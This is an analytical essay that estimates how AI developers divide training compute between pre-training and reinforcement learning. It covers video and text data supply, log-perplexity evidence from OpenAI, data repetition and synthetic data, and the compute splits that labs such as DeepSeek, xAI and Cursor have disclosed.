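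Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all types of data together would provide 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. These FLOP figures are upper limits that assume developers build much larger models to match the data. Images make up about half of the visual data in the central estimate. Epoch AI based its figure of 10 trillion images on the number of photographs people take each year, many of which never leave a private phone or account. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI said only that multimodal data might increase the public stock "10x or more".

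### How much data vision can use

The best evidence that video could take up a lot of compute comes from Tong and colleagues, who fitted Chinchilla scaling laws separately for language and vision within one model. According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, the best number of tokens for a compute budget *C* grew as $C^{0.53}$ for language and $C^{0.63}$ for vision.

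The small difference between those exponents means that the best amount of training data grows much faster with model size for vision than for language. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the best model size *N* grows as $C^{0.47}$ for language and $C^{0.37}$ for vision. The best number of tokens for a model of size *N* therefore grows as $N^{0.53/0.47}$, or $N^{1.13}$, for language and $N^{0.63/0.37}$, or $N^{1.70}$, for vision. The ratio of visual to text tokens grows as roughly $N^{0.57}$. It increases by a factor of 14 from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and by a factor of about 51 from 1 billion to 1 trillion, as The Decoder reports.

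Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model did best with equal numbers of text and visual tokens. At 100 billion parameters, the best mixture would have 14 visual tokens for each text token, and vision would take 93% of pre-training compute, a very large new demand. But this is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with about 1.5 billion active parameters, and a mixture-of-experts design halved the asymmetry between vision and language. The mixture is also best for a developer who values visual and language skills equally. A company that mostly sells coding agents would use a much smaller share of visual data.

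### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun often argues for the knowledge in video by comparing a language model with a four-year-old. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gave the model 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \times 10 \approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

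He concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model.

By July 2026 that lead had disappeared. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in Paris where LeCun estimated both the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him from the same event: "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs."

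LeCun explains the calculation behind the newer version in an undated interview clip covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. He now counts 20 to 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. He puts the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier rate. The child's total falls tenfold and the model's rises about fivefold, which accounts for the whole change in the comparison. Most of that change comes from a different assumption about the optic nerve's data rate, so the comparison is accurate to within an order of magnitude or two at best.

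The comparison also counts all bytes received, including many that carry no new information. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes at LeCun's newer rate, as many bytes as 40 million tokens of text, or about 400 novels. The second half of that minute adds almost nothing to the first. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it still contains a lot of information about how the world works. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he extends the comparison to blind children, who learn through touch. Blind children grow up to talk, reason and plan without visual data, so a large volume of it can't be necessary for general intelligence, though it may still help.

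Children also learn language from relatively few words. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears 105 million words by the age of four, a deliberately high figure that assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens is trained on about 150,000 times as many words. What a child sees may make up the difference, but counting bytes can't rule out that children just learn more from each example, perhaps because of how evolution shaped the brain.

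At 256 tokens a second, a child's 16,000 waking hours come to 15 billion tokens. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. If a model could learn what a toddler knows from what a toddler sees, video would add very little to training compute. Video will take a lot of compute only if models learn from it far less efficiently than children do, or if developers want them to learn much more than a toddler knows.

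### Predicting video without predicting pixels

In his own research, LeCun is trying to make learning from video efficient. He argues that predicting the next frame pixel by pixel fails because most of the detail is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what comes into view, so the model produces a blurry average. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the scene into an abstract representation and predicts only that. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun (2026) recalls his surprise that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text", after he had spent at least ten years on the same idea for video. Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, took a middle course and predicted the representation that a fixed image encoder gives each frame. Both JEPA and this method count as pre-training.

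A method that discards unpredictable detail may need fewer tokens and a smaller model. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim a small model well supplied with data can represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, learning from video would look more promising, but it would be less likely to take enormous amounts of compute.

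LeCun expects prediction to matter more than RL. In his 2024 slides, he recommends abandoning RL in favour of planning with a world model, and using RL only to make corrections when a plan turns out badly. In *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (2025), he dismissed the plan of scaling language models and inventing "new tweaks on RL". If the whole industry adopted his design, pre-training would probably take most training compute. But the largest labs are not mainly building such systems, so his view is weak evidence about how compute will be split in the next few language models.

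### Audio, measurements, robots and screens

Audio would add less than video. Epoch AI estimated that there are 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't just duplicate a video or a transcript. Podcasts account for about 350 billion seconds and the songs on Spotify for only 24 billion. At a little under 100 tokens a second, the total is 50 to 100 trillion tokens, and training our 100-billion-parameter model on them would take at most 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who only wants the words can transcribe the audio. At 150 words a minute, speech makes about 3 text tokens a second, so transcripts of all those podcasts would total roughly a trillion tokens. Training on raw audio takes more compute, but it preserves tone, accent, music and background noise, which matter for a voice assistant and probably much less for a coding agent.

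Scientific archives hold less useful training data than their size suggests. Genetic databases hold petabytes, but much of that is repeated, because at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people. Epoch AI put all biological sequence data at tens of trillions of tokens after removing duplicates. Astronomical records might add more, but Villalobos and colleagues left them out because nobody had shown that they help to train language models.

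Robot recordings include the robot's actions, which ordinary video lacks, but there are few robots. A fleet of 10,000, each recording ten hours a day, would produce 36.5 million hours a year, about 1.5% of what is on YouTube. Screen recordings could grow much faster. One million office workers, each recording 2,000 hours a year, would produce 2 billion hours, nearly as much as YouTube holds. Most of that footage would show screens that barely change, and it would be full of private messages and company secrets. Epoch AI left recordings of device activity out of its estimate.

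### Getting hold of the video

Copyright might not reduce the volume of data much. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that most people who post material online would struggle to prove that a developer had used it, and that large publishers can sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media did to OpenAI. It was writing mainly about text, and it thought restrictions would affect the best sources most. With video, restrictions may likewise most affect film, television and professional teaching videos, whose owners can afford to sue.

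Access to video is also more concentrated than access to text. Text is spread over millions of sites, but Epoch AI's video estimate rests on YouTube alone, which Google owns. Google can train on files it already stores, subject to its agreements with the people who made them. A rival has to scrape the site, negotiate with Google or license videos from their owners. Tong and colleagues used YouTube videos while most of them worked at Meta, so rivals can get some of this data, but a research dataset is much smaller than billions of hours. If video turns out to be valuable, the compute split may differ between companies, and Google would have the most reason to spend on pre-training.

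Storage is a smaller obstacle. At 1 megabit a second, 8.6 trillion seconds of video take up about 1.1 exabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as 300 trillion tokens of text. But a developer could keep only the encoded version, which takes up 4.4 petabytes at 256 tokens a second and 2 bytes a token. Someone would still have to download and decode every file once.

Duplication probably removes more than any of these. People upload the same clip many times, music videos may show a single still image, and a lecturer can leave one slide up for ten minutes. Many videos also show or recite things people have written down elsewhere. Removing this repetition improves the data but lowers the compute forecast.

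### How much video would outweigh RL

Suppose a lab trains the 100-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens of text, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then generates and trains on 100 trillion rollout tokens, which takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. RL therefore uses 73% of the total compute. For pre-training to match RL, the lab would need to add 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 83 trillion video tokens. At 256 tokens per second of video, that is 90 million hours, under 4% of YouTube. At 22 tokens per second, it is about a billion hours, or 44%.

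So there is enough video to keep pre-training larger than RL, at least for a lab that can get access to it. But the lab could make RL larger again by generating more rollouts, which doesn't require data from anyone else. The video also has to be worth training on, and *AI in 2030* makes its forecast conditional on this. Epoch AI expected developers to use much more multimodal data in the near term, partly because models' visual skills lagged behind their skills with text, but it was uncertain whether this would continue afterward.

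## The case that better base models will keep pre-training central

Developers may be able to keep pre-training worthwhile without video. Some researchers expect that models will keep gaining new abilities as they get better at predicting text and code, and that RL will mainly bring those abilities out. The clearest statement of this view is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026.

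Pachocki describes AI development as a sequence in which a lab builds a large computer, pre-trains a model on a huge unstructured dataset, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to elicit "the latent capabilities of that model". His best example is reasoning. GPT-4 could already make good use of a written chain of thought, which prompted OpenAI to train models to do this deliberately. On this account, surprising new abilities come mainly from pre-training, and post-training directs them at particular uses.

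Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work similarly. Pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) lets the model apply it. Raschka thinks that pre-training never stalled and that people talked about it less because it was "boring". He expects the big labs to keep investing in it.

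OpenAI's business decisions have also favored text. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman, whose company had just given up video generation, says the debate about how far text models can go is over, because they are "going to go to AGI". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* says that OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free computing capacity for a new model, codenamed Spud. But OpenAI had already finished pre-training Spud, so any chips freed for Spud went to later work on it, such as post-training or serving customers. OpenAI could also still train its models on video without selling generated video.

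### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki's evidence is a series of log-perplexity scores for OpenAI's base models. To calculate log-perplexity, a developer runs the model on text it hasn't seen, records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all *T* tokens:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", then "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

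Pachocki calls such a model a compressor because better predictions let a program shrink a file further. If the model gave a token probability *p*, the program needs about −log₂ *p* bits to store it, so the three words above would take six bits.

OpenAI's test text is code from inside the company, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, changed little until late 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once scores fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76.

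| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open problems | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The fall from 2.49 to 2.14 is only 14%, but small improvements per token multiply over a long passage. Over 100 tokens, the later model gives the actual code about 4 million times the probability GPT-4 does ($e^{0.152 \times 100}$). This may partly explain why a modest change in the average can accompany a large change in what a model can do over many steps.

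Nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki says he doesn't know what models will be able to do at 0.68. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an older online discussion, suggests that the smooth overall curve may be the average of hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which improves in its own burst. If so, a lab could forecast the average well and still be surprised by which skill appears next.

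### Doubts about the curve

The mathematical results came from a complete system, so it is hard to credit them to the base model alone. Zvi accepts Pachocki's account but points out that everything at OpenAI was improving at the same time. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, credits years of research in pre-training, RL and alignment together. A fairer test would apply the same RL to an older and a newer base model and compare the results.

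Another problem is that the test text is code. A lab that puts more code into its training mix will probably get a better score on code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix as an example of what pre-training teams adjust. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and he chose this dataset because it is the one OpenAI relies on most today. Skill with code is valuable in its own right, but the curve would be better evidence of general intelligence if OpenAI published a similar one for other kinds of text.

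According to Zvi, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and says OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of data. He also worries about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the published scores may not correct for this.

If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would spread the same total error over fewer tokens, and its score would rise from 0.913 to 0.961. A later model that scored 0.913 would then be about 5% better than GPT-4. A change to longer tokens would therefore hide some of the progress made after GPT-4, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has suggested that labs could report bits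 per byte, which divides the error by the length of the original file and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

A good score also doesn't guarantee correct answers, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.01 once. Its log-perplexity is 0.56, despite one bad mistake. Another model gives the right token a probability of 0.51 all ten times. It always ranks the right token first, but its score is worse, at 0.67, because the score also depends on how confident the model is in the right token. The second model might still be the better choice for a long proof or program, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

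### Large gains on a flat base

The strongest evidence against Pachocki's view comes from 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's models improved a lot but the scores of their base models hardly changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 the following August. If Kourabi and Patel are right that both models used GPT-4o as their base, OpenAI gained 7.3 points in under eight months without a better base model. By comparison, models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

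Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's log-perplexity, though it leads to "a drastic increase in capabilities". Someone who thinks post-training draws out abilities the base model already has can say that OpenAI took more than two years to draw out some of GPT-4's. That may well be true, but the claim is hard to refute because any improvement on an unchanged base can count as late elicitation. Better evidence would be if further RL stopped helping one base model, and the same RL then helped again on a stronger one.

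The flat period is also only weak evidence that pre-training had stopped working. By early 2025, OpenAI had a much better base model, GPT-4.5, but did not use it for GPT-5. Zvi says GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. OpenAI therefore took more than a year to return to a level it had already reached, presumably with a model cheaper to run for RL and for customers.

### A better base and the compute behind it

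OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to AI systems that automate the research. It doesn't say how much was due to research and how much to compute, and its chart plots scores against dates without showing FLOP. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The scores alone don't pin the compute down, because nobody knows their floor, the *E* in the Chinchilla formula. If a developer grows the model and its data in balance, the error above the floor shrinks as

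$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.15}$$

with the text values of α and β given earlier. The same fall from 0.913 to 0.761 then implies very different amounts of compute.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable error removed | Growth in compute needed, with no better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 37% | 20-fold |
| 0.6 | 49% | 76-fold |

Pachocki expects future models to reach 0.68 and rules out a floor of zero, so he must think the floor is between the two. The exponents come from general text, so they may not fit OpenAI's code. Better methods would also have replaced some of the compute.

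Suleyman responded to Pachocki's essay by reporting that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which he placed in "the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that he had gone further in October, telling employees that Microsoft had the stronger base model and had trained it with a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

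Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained the model for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. With a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, and the midpoint utilisation of 0.25 used earlier, pre-training took

$$16{,}000 \times 38 \times 86{,}400 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times 0.25 \approx 3.3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

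If Suleyman's ratio is right, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate ranges from 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ for utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35, and 8-bit arithmetic could double it. Nobody outside the two companies has checked the ratio. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports that Microsoft also claims 4 to 12 times the pre-training efficiency of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. Suleyman gave employees only the upper figure.

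Even an exact pre-training figure would not show how labs split compute between pre-training and RL. Suppose two labs each use 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train a model that scores 0.80. One then uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on RL and the other uses 4 × 10²⁶. Pre-training takes 67% of the compute at the first lab and 20% at the second, but both report the same score because they measure it before RL begins. Pachocki's evidence supports the claim that pre-training is important to capability, but it is of very little use for determining which stage takes more compute.

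A better base could increase RL's share. If the old base model solves a hard task once in a thousand attempts and the new one once in ten, RL on that task goes from nearly useless to productive, and the lab has a reason to do more of it. A better base can also leave more for post-training to fix. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but bad at working out what its user wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would make its next models nicer to work with, and much of that effort is likely to be post-training.

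Efficiency gains have an equally uncertain effect on pre-training's share of compute. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a large number of pre-training advances as soon as 2027. A lab that can reach the same score with a quarter of the compute might move the rest to RL, or it might use as much compute for pre-training as before and get a better base model.

### Getting more out of the same text

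For pre-training to keep growing on text alone, developers also have to cope with the limited supply of human writing. In 2026, Microsoft still had more text than it used, though the best text was scarce. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active parameters. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a summary by zrss, reports that the main training run for its base model used 30 trillion tokens. On average, Microsoft went through its web text only 0.55 times and its PDFs 0.53 times, leaving nearly half of each unused, but it went through another source 5.28 times. In mid-training, it used 3.55 trillion more tokens from the same corpus, aiming for 55% code, 35% science and maths, and 10% background material.

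Repetition works well at first. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models for up to 900 billion tokens with different amounts of repetition. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text. Beyond that, each pass was worth less than the one before. If a developer has *U* unique tokens and repeats them *R* times after the first pass, their formula gives the equivalent amount of fresh text as

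$$T_{\text{effective}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15.4$$

Training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.6 times as much, 40 passes to 15.2 times, and no number of passes exceeds 16.4 times. But every pass adds to the compute used. Sixteen passes over 30 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. Training on new text would achieve the same result with about a third less compute.

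In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model a developer could train from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Adding parameters and more passes over the text made the models memorise it, and their predictions on new text got worse. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Error then fell steadily as the models grew, following a power law closely enough for the researchers to estimate the error of an infinitely large model.

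Training several models separately on the same text and pooling their predictions lowered the limit, since each model had learned somewhat different things. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the estimated limit for all the methods together. A developer could serve customers with one model instead of the whole group, because a single student model an eighth of the group's size kept 83% of the benefit from combining them. In a separate test on mathematical text, the methods made continued pre-training 17.5 times as data-efficient.

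Microsoft's main run used 150,000 times as many tokens as this experiment, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation. But if the gain does persist, a shortage of text would raise demand for pre-training compute. Training five separate 100-billion-parameter models, each for 16 passes over 30 trillion tokens, would take 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a typical frontier run in late 2026. A lab would do this only if the better base model were worth more than the same compute spent on RL.

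Rewriting training text varies the wording when a model sees the same knowledge repeatedly. In its 2025 report on its model Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared three ways to expose a model to the same knowledge ten times, testing each on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. Moonshot used another language model to rewrite the text, which could introduce factual errors.

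Synthetic text seems to work best when mixed with natural text. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on textbook-style synthetic text alone did notably worse. Using a model with more than about 8 billion parameters to write the synthetic text did not necessarily produce better training data.

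That last result matters because the size of the model that generates synthetic text affects how much compute the text takes. An 8-billion-parameter model uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate a token, under 3% of the 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP used to train the 100-billion-parameter model on it. If the two models were the same size, generation would add a third to the training compute for each synthetic token. A developer who discards most of the generated text could easily use more compute generating it than training on what remains.

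## What developers have disclosed about the split

Developers seldom publish how much compute each stage of a named model took. The table below collects what some of them have disclosed, along with outside estimates. Epoch AI made most of the estimates for the early reasoning models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the earliest claim in the table that RL had caught up with pre-training. The two highest figures are for coding models from Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. The first is from *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), and the second is from the product page for Composer 2.5. For GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports only how many chips OpenAI used. Percentages are relative to the base model's pre-training compute unless the table gives another comparison.

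| Model | Date | Figure | Unit | Who says so | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 20% | FLOP | Epoch AI, estimate | RL |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | Ten times o1 | Compute, undefined | OpenAI, as read by Epoch AI | Probably RL |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | Under 1% | FLOP, from chip-hours | Nvidia, converted by Epoch AI | RL |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | Under 0.01% | FLOP | Epoch AI, estimate | RL |
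| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Probably under 5% | Compute | Kourabi and Patel, estimate | Post-training |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Compute, undefined | xAI | RL |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost | DeepSeek | Post-training |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | January 2026 | Around 5% | Compute | Kourabi and Patel, estimate | Post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Compute, undefined | Cursor | Post-training |
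| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of the total | Compute, undefined | Cursor | Continued pre-training and RL |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Over 100,000 GPUs, no split | Chips | OpenAI, reported by Axios | The training run, stage not given |

### Small shares in the first reasoning models

OpenAI's tenfold figure compares o3's RL compute with o1's, so it doesn't show how either model's compute was split between pre-training and RL. Suppose both models were trained from the same base. If RL for o1 took 1% as much compute as pre-training, RL for o3 took 10%. If RL for o1 took 10%, RL for o3 took as much as pre-training. Epoch AI also thinks the experiments needed to find which problems and reward models work could have used far more compute than the main training runs.

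DeepSeek's R1 is easier to check because its size and pre-training data are public. A comment in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online discussion, gives 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion pre-training tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 2 trillion RL tokens, as Epoch AI estimates, and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, RL took

$$8 \times 3.7\times10^{10} \times 2\times10^{12} \approx 5.9\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

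which is Epoch AI's 20%. At typical cloud prices that was about $1 million of RL on top of $6 million of pre-training. The weakest number in the calculation is the 2 trillion tokens, and RL's share changes in proportion to it.

DeepSeek reported a post-training budget for V3.2 of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. That is a minimum, and the true figure could be well above R1's 20%, so the two figures don't show that post-training fell relative to pre-training. DeepSeek also counted all post-training, whereas Epoch AI counted only R1's RL. If "cost" means chip-hours and RL ran at half the utilisation of pre-training, the minimum is only 5% of pre-training FLOP.

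Nvidia reported that RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 H100 chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated this at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 30% utilisation. Nvidia had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, so RL added 0.4% to the pre-training compute. At the lower utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, it added less than 0.2%.

Microsoft used far less RL to train Phi-4-reasoning, running 90 steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens per attempt off a graph, which makes about 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that takes around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the pre-training compute.

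Yet Llama-Nemotron scored about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks, partly because Nvidia first fine-tuned it on reasoning generated by R1. Microsoft likewise used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done the RL for those teacher models. Adding all of R1's RL compute to Nvidia's would bring the total to 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, still only about 2% of the Llama base's pre-training compute.

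Most of the gap between R1's 20% and Nvidia's 0.4% comes from the pre-training compute of their base models. Nvidia used about a quarter as many RL FLOP as DeepSeek, and its base model had taken 13 times as much pre-training compute. The same RL run can therefore be a large or tiny share of compute, depending on how much pre-training its base model had.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said it had run RL at the scale of pre-training, using roughly ten times as much compute as it had for Grok 3's RL. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If half of that went to RL, xAI spent about $250 million on it, already within the range Amodei had described as a goal in January.

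But "the scale of pre-training" could mean equal chip-hours instead of equal FLOP, in which case RL took only about a third of the FLOP at the midpoint utilisation figures. xAI's claim is good evidence that a large lab was willing to devote a lot of compute to RL by mid-2025, though much weaker evidence that RL took exactly half of the chip-hours or the FLOP.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, shows how RL's share can rise without more RL if pre-training shrinks. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. With these methods, a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the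 pre-training.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Using the new methods, a developer could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. Post-training's share of the cost rises from 1% to 9%, although the developer spends no more on it. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would put GPT-4.5 well above the example's $202 million. The tenfold saving also varies between benchmarks.

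GPT-5's lower total training compute also puts little limit on RL's share. If OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 with a tenth of GPT-4.5's total training compute, it could have used almost nine times that amount on post-training and still stayed below GPT-4.5's total. Post-training would then have taken nearly 90% of GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI doubts that OpenAI could have scaled post-training that far in the time it had.

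OpenAI was short of time partly because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and partly because people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Starting from GPT-4.5 would have taken more compute per rollout and slowed testing. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a bigger model into a smaller one. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

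Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had more chips and had learned to scale post-training productively. A year later, OpenAI described the training run for GPT-6 Astra as its largest so far, with over 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. If "largest" refers to compute, the prediction was right, which is plausible given the number of GPUs. At the peak speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Microsoft's run, 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips do about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training a day. They would pass the top of Denain and Wu's range for GPT-4.5 in about 65 days, or 130 days if the whole run were RL.

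The prediction concerned total compute, so OpenAI could have fulfilled it by doing more pre-training, more RL or both.

### Cursor's 85%

Cursor is the only developer in the table that claims to have used substantially more compute for post-training than for pre-training. It built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. It says that post-training the new model took more compute than pre-training the base model, but it doesn't name the base model or give any FLOP figures.

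Together, the two statements suggest that Composer 1's RL took about a twentieth as much compute as pre-training its base, if post-training was nearly all RL and only just exceeded pre-training. RL's share of Cursor's combined compute would then have risen from around 5% to half in a few months, similar to the growth Epoch AI saw between o1 and o3.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on CursorBench, a private test drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Composer 1 scored 38.0%. Composer 1.5, which used twenty times as much RL on the same base model, scored only 6.2 points higher, at 44.2%. Composer 2, released in March 2026, scored 61.3%, but Cursor had also switched to a new base, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and added continued pre-training on code before RL. Kimi K2.5 alone scored 36.0%, so Cursor's additional training raised its score by 25.3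 points.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor says 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for the base. Later training therefore took about 5.7 times as much compute as the base.

That figure includes continued pre-training, which many people would count as pre-training. Cursor used the same recipe as for Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In that recipe, the model first trains mainly on code, mostly in stretches of 32,000 tokens, then more briefly in stretches of up to 256,000. A short round of supervised fine-tuning follows, and then RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a different optimiser for continued pre-training than the Composer 2 report does, which suggests that Cursor ran this stage again for the new model.

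RL probably took most of Composer 2.5's compute, if Cursor's 85% is a share of FLOP. RL takes more than half of the total unless continued pre-training takes at least 35 of those 85 percentage points. The base takes the other 15 points, and both kinds of pre-training use 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so to reach 35 points, continued pre-training would need 35/15, or 2.3 times, as many tokens as Moonshot used for the whole base. That would be at least 35 trillion tokens, most of them code. Microsoft's mid-training, also heavy in code, used 3.55 trillion. Continued pre-training of that size would take at most about 4 points, leaving around 81% of the total for RL and the short fine-tuning stage.

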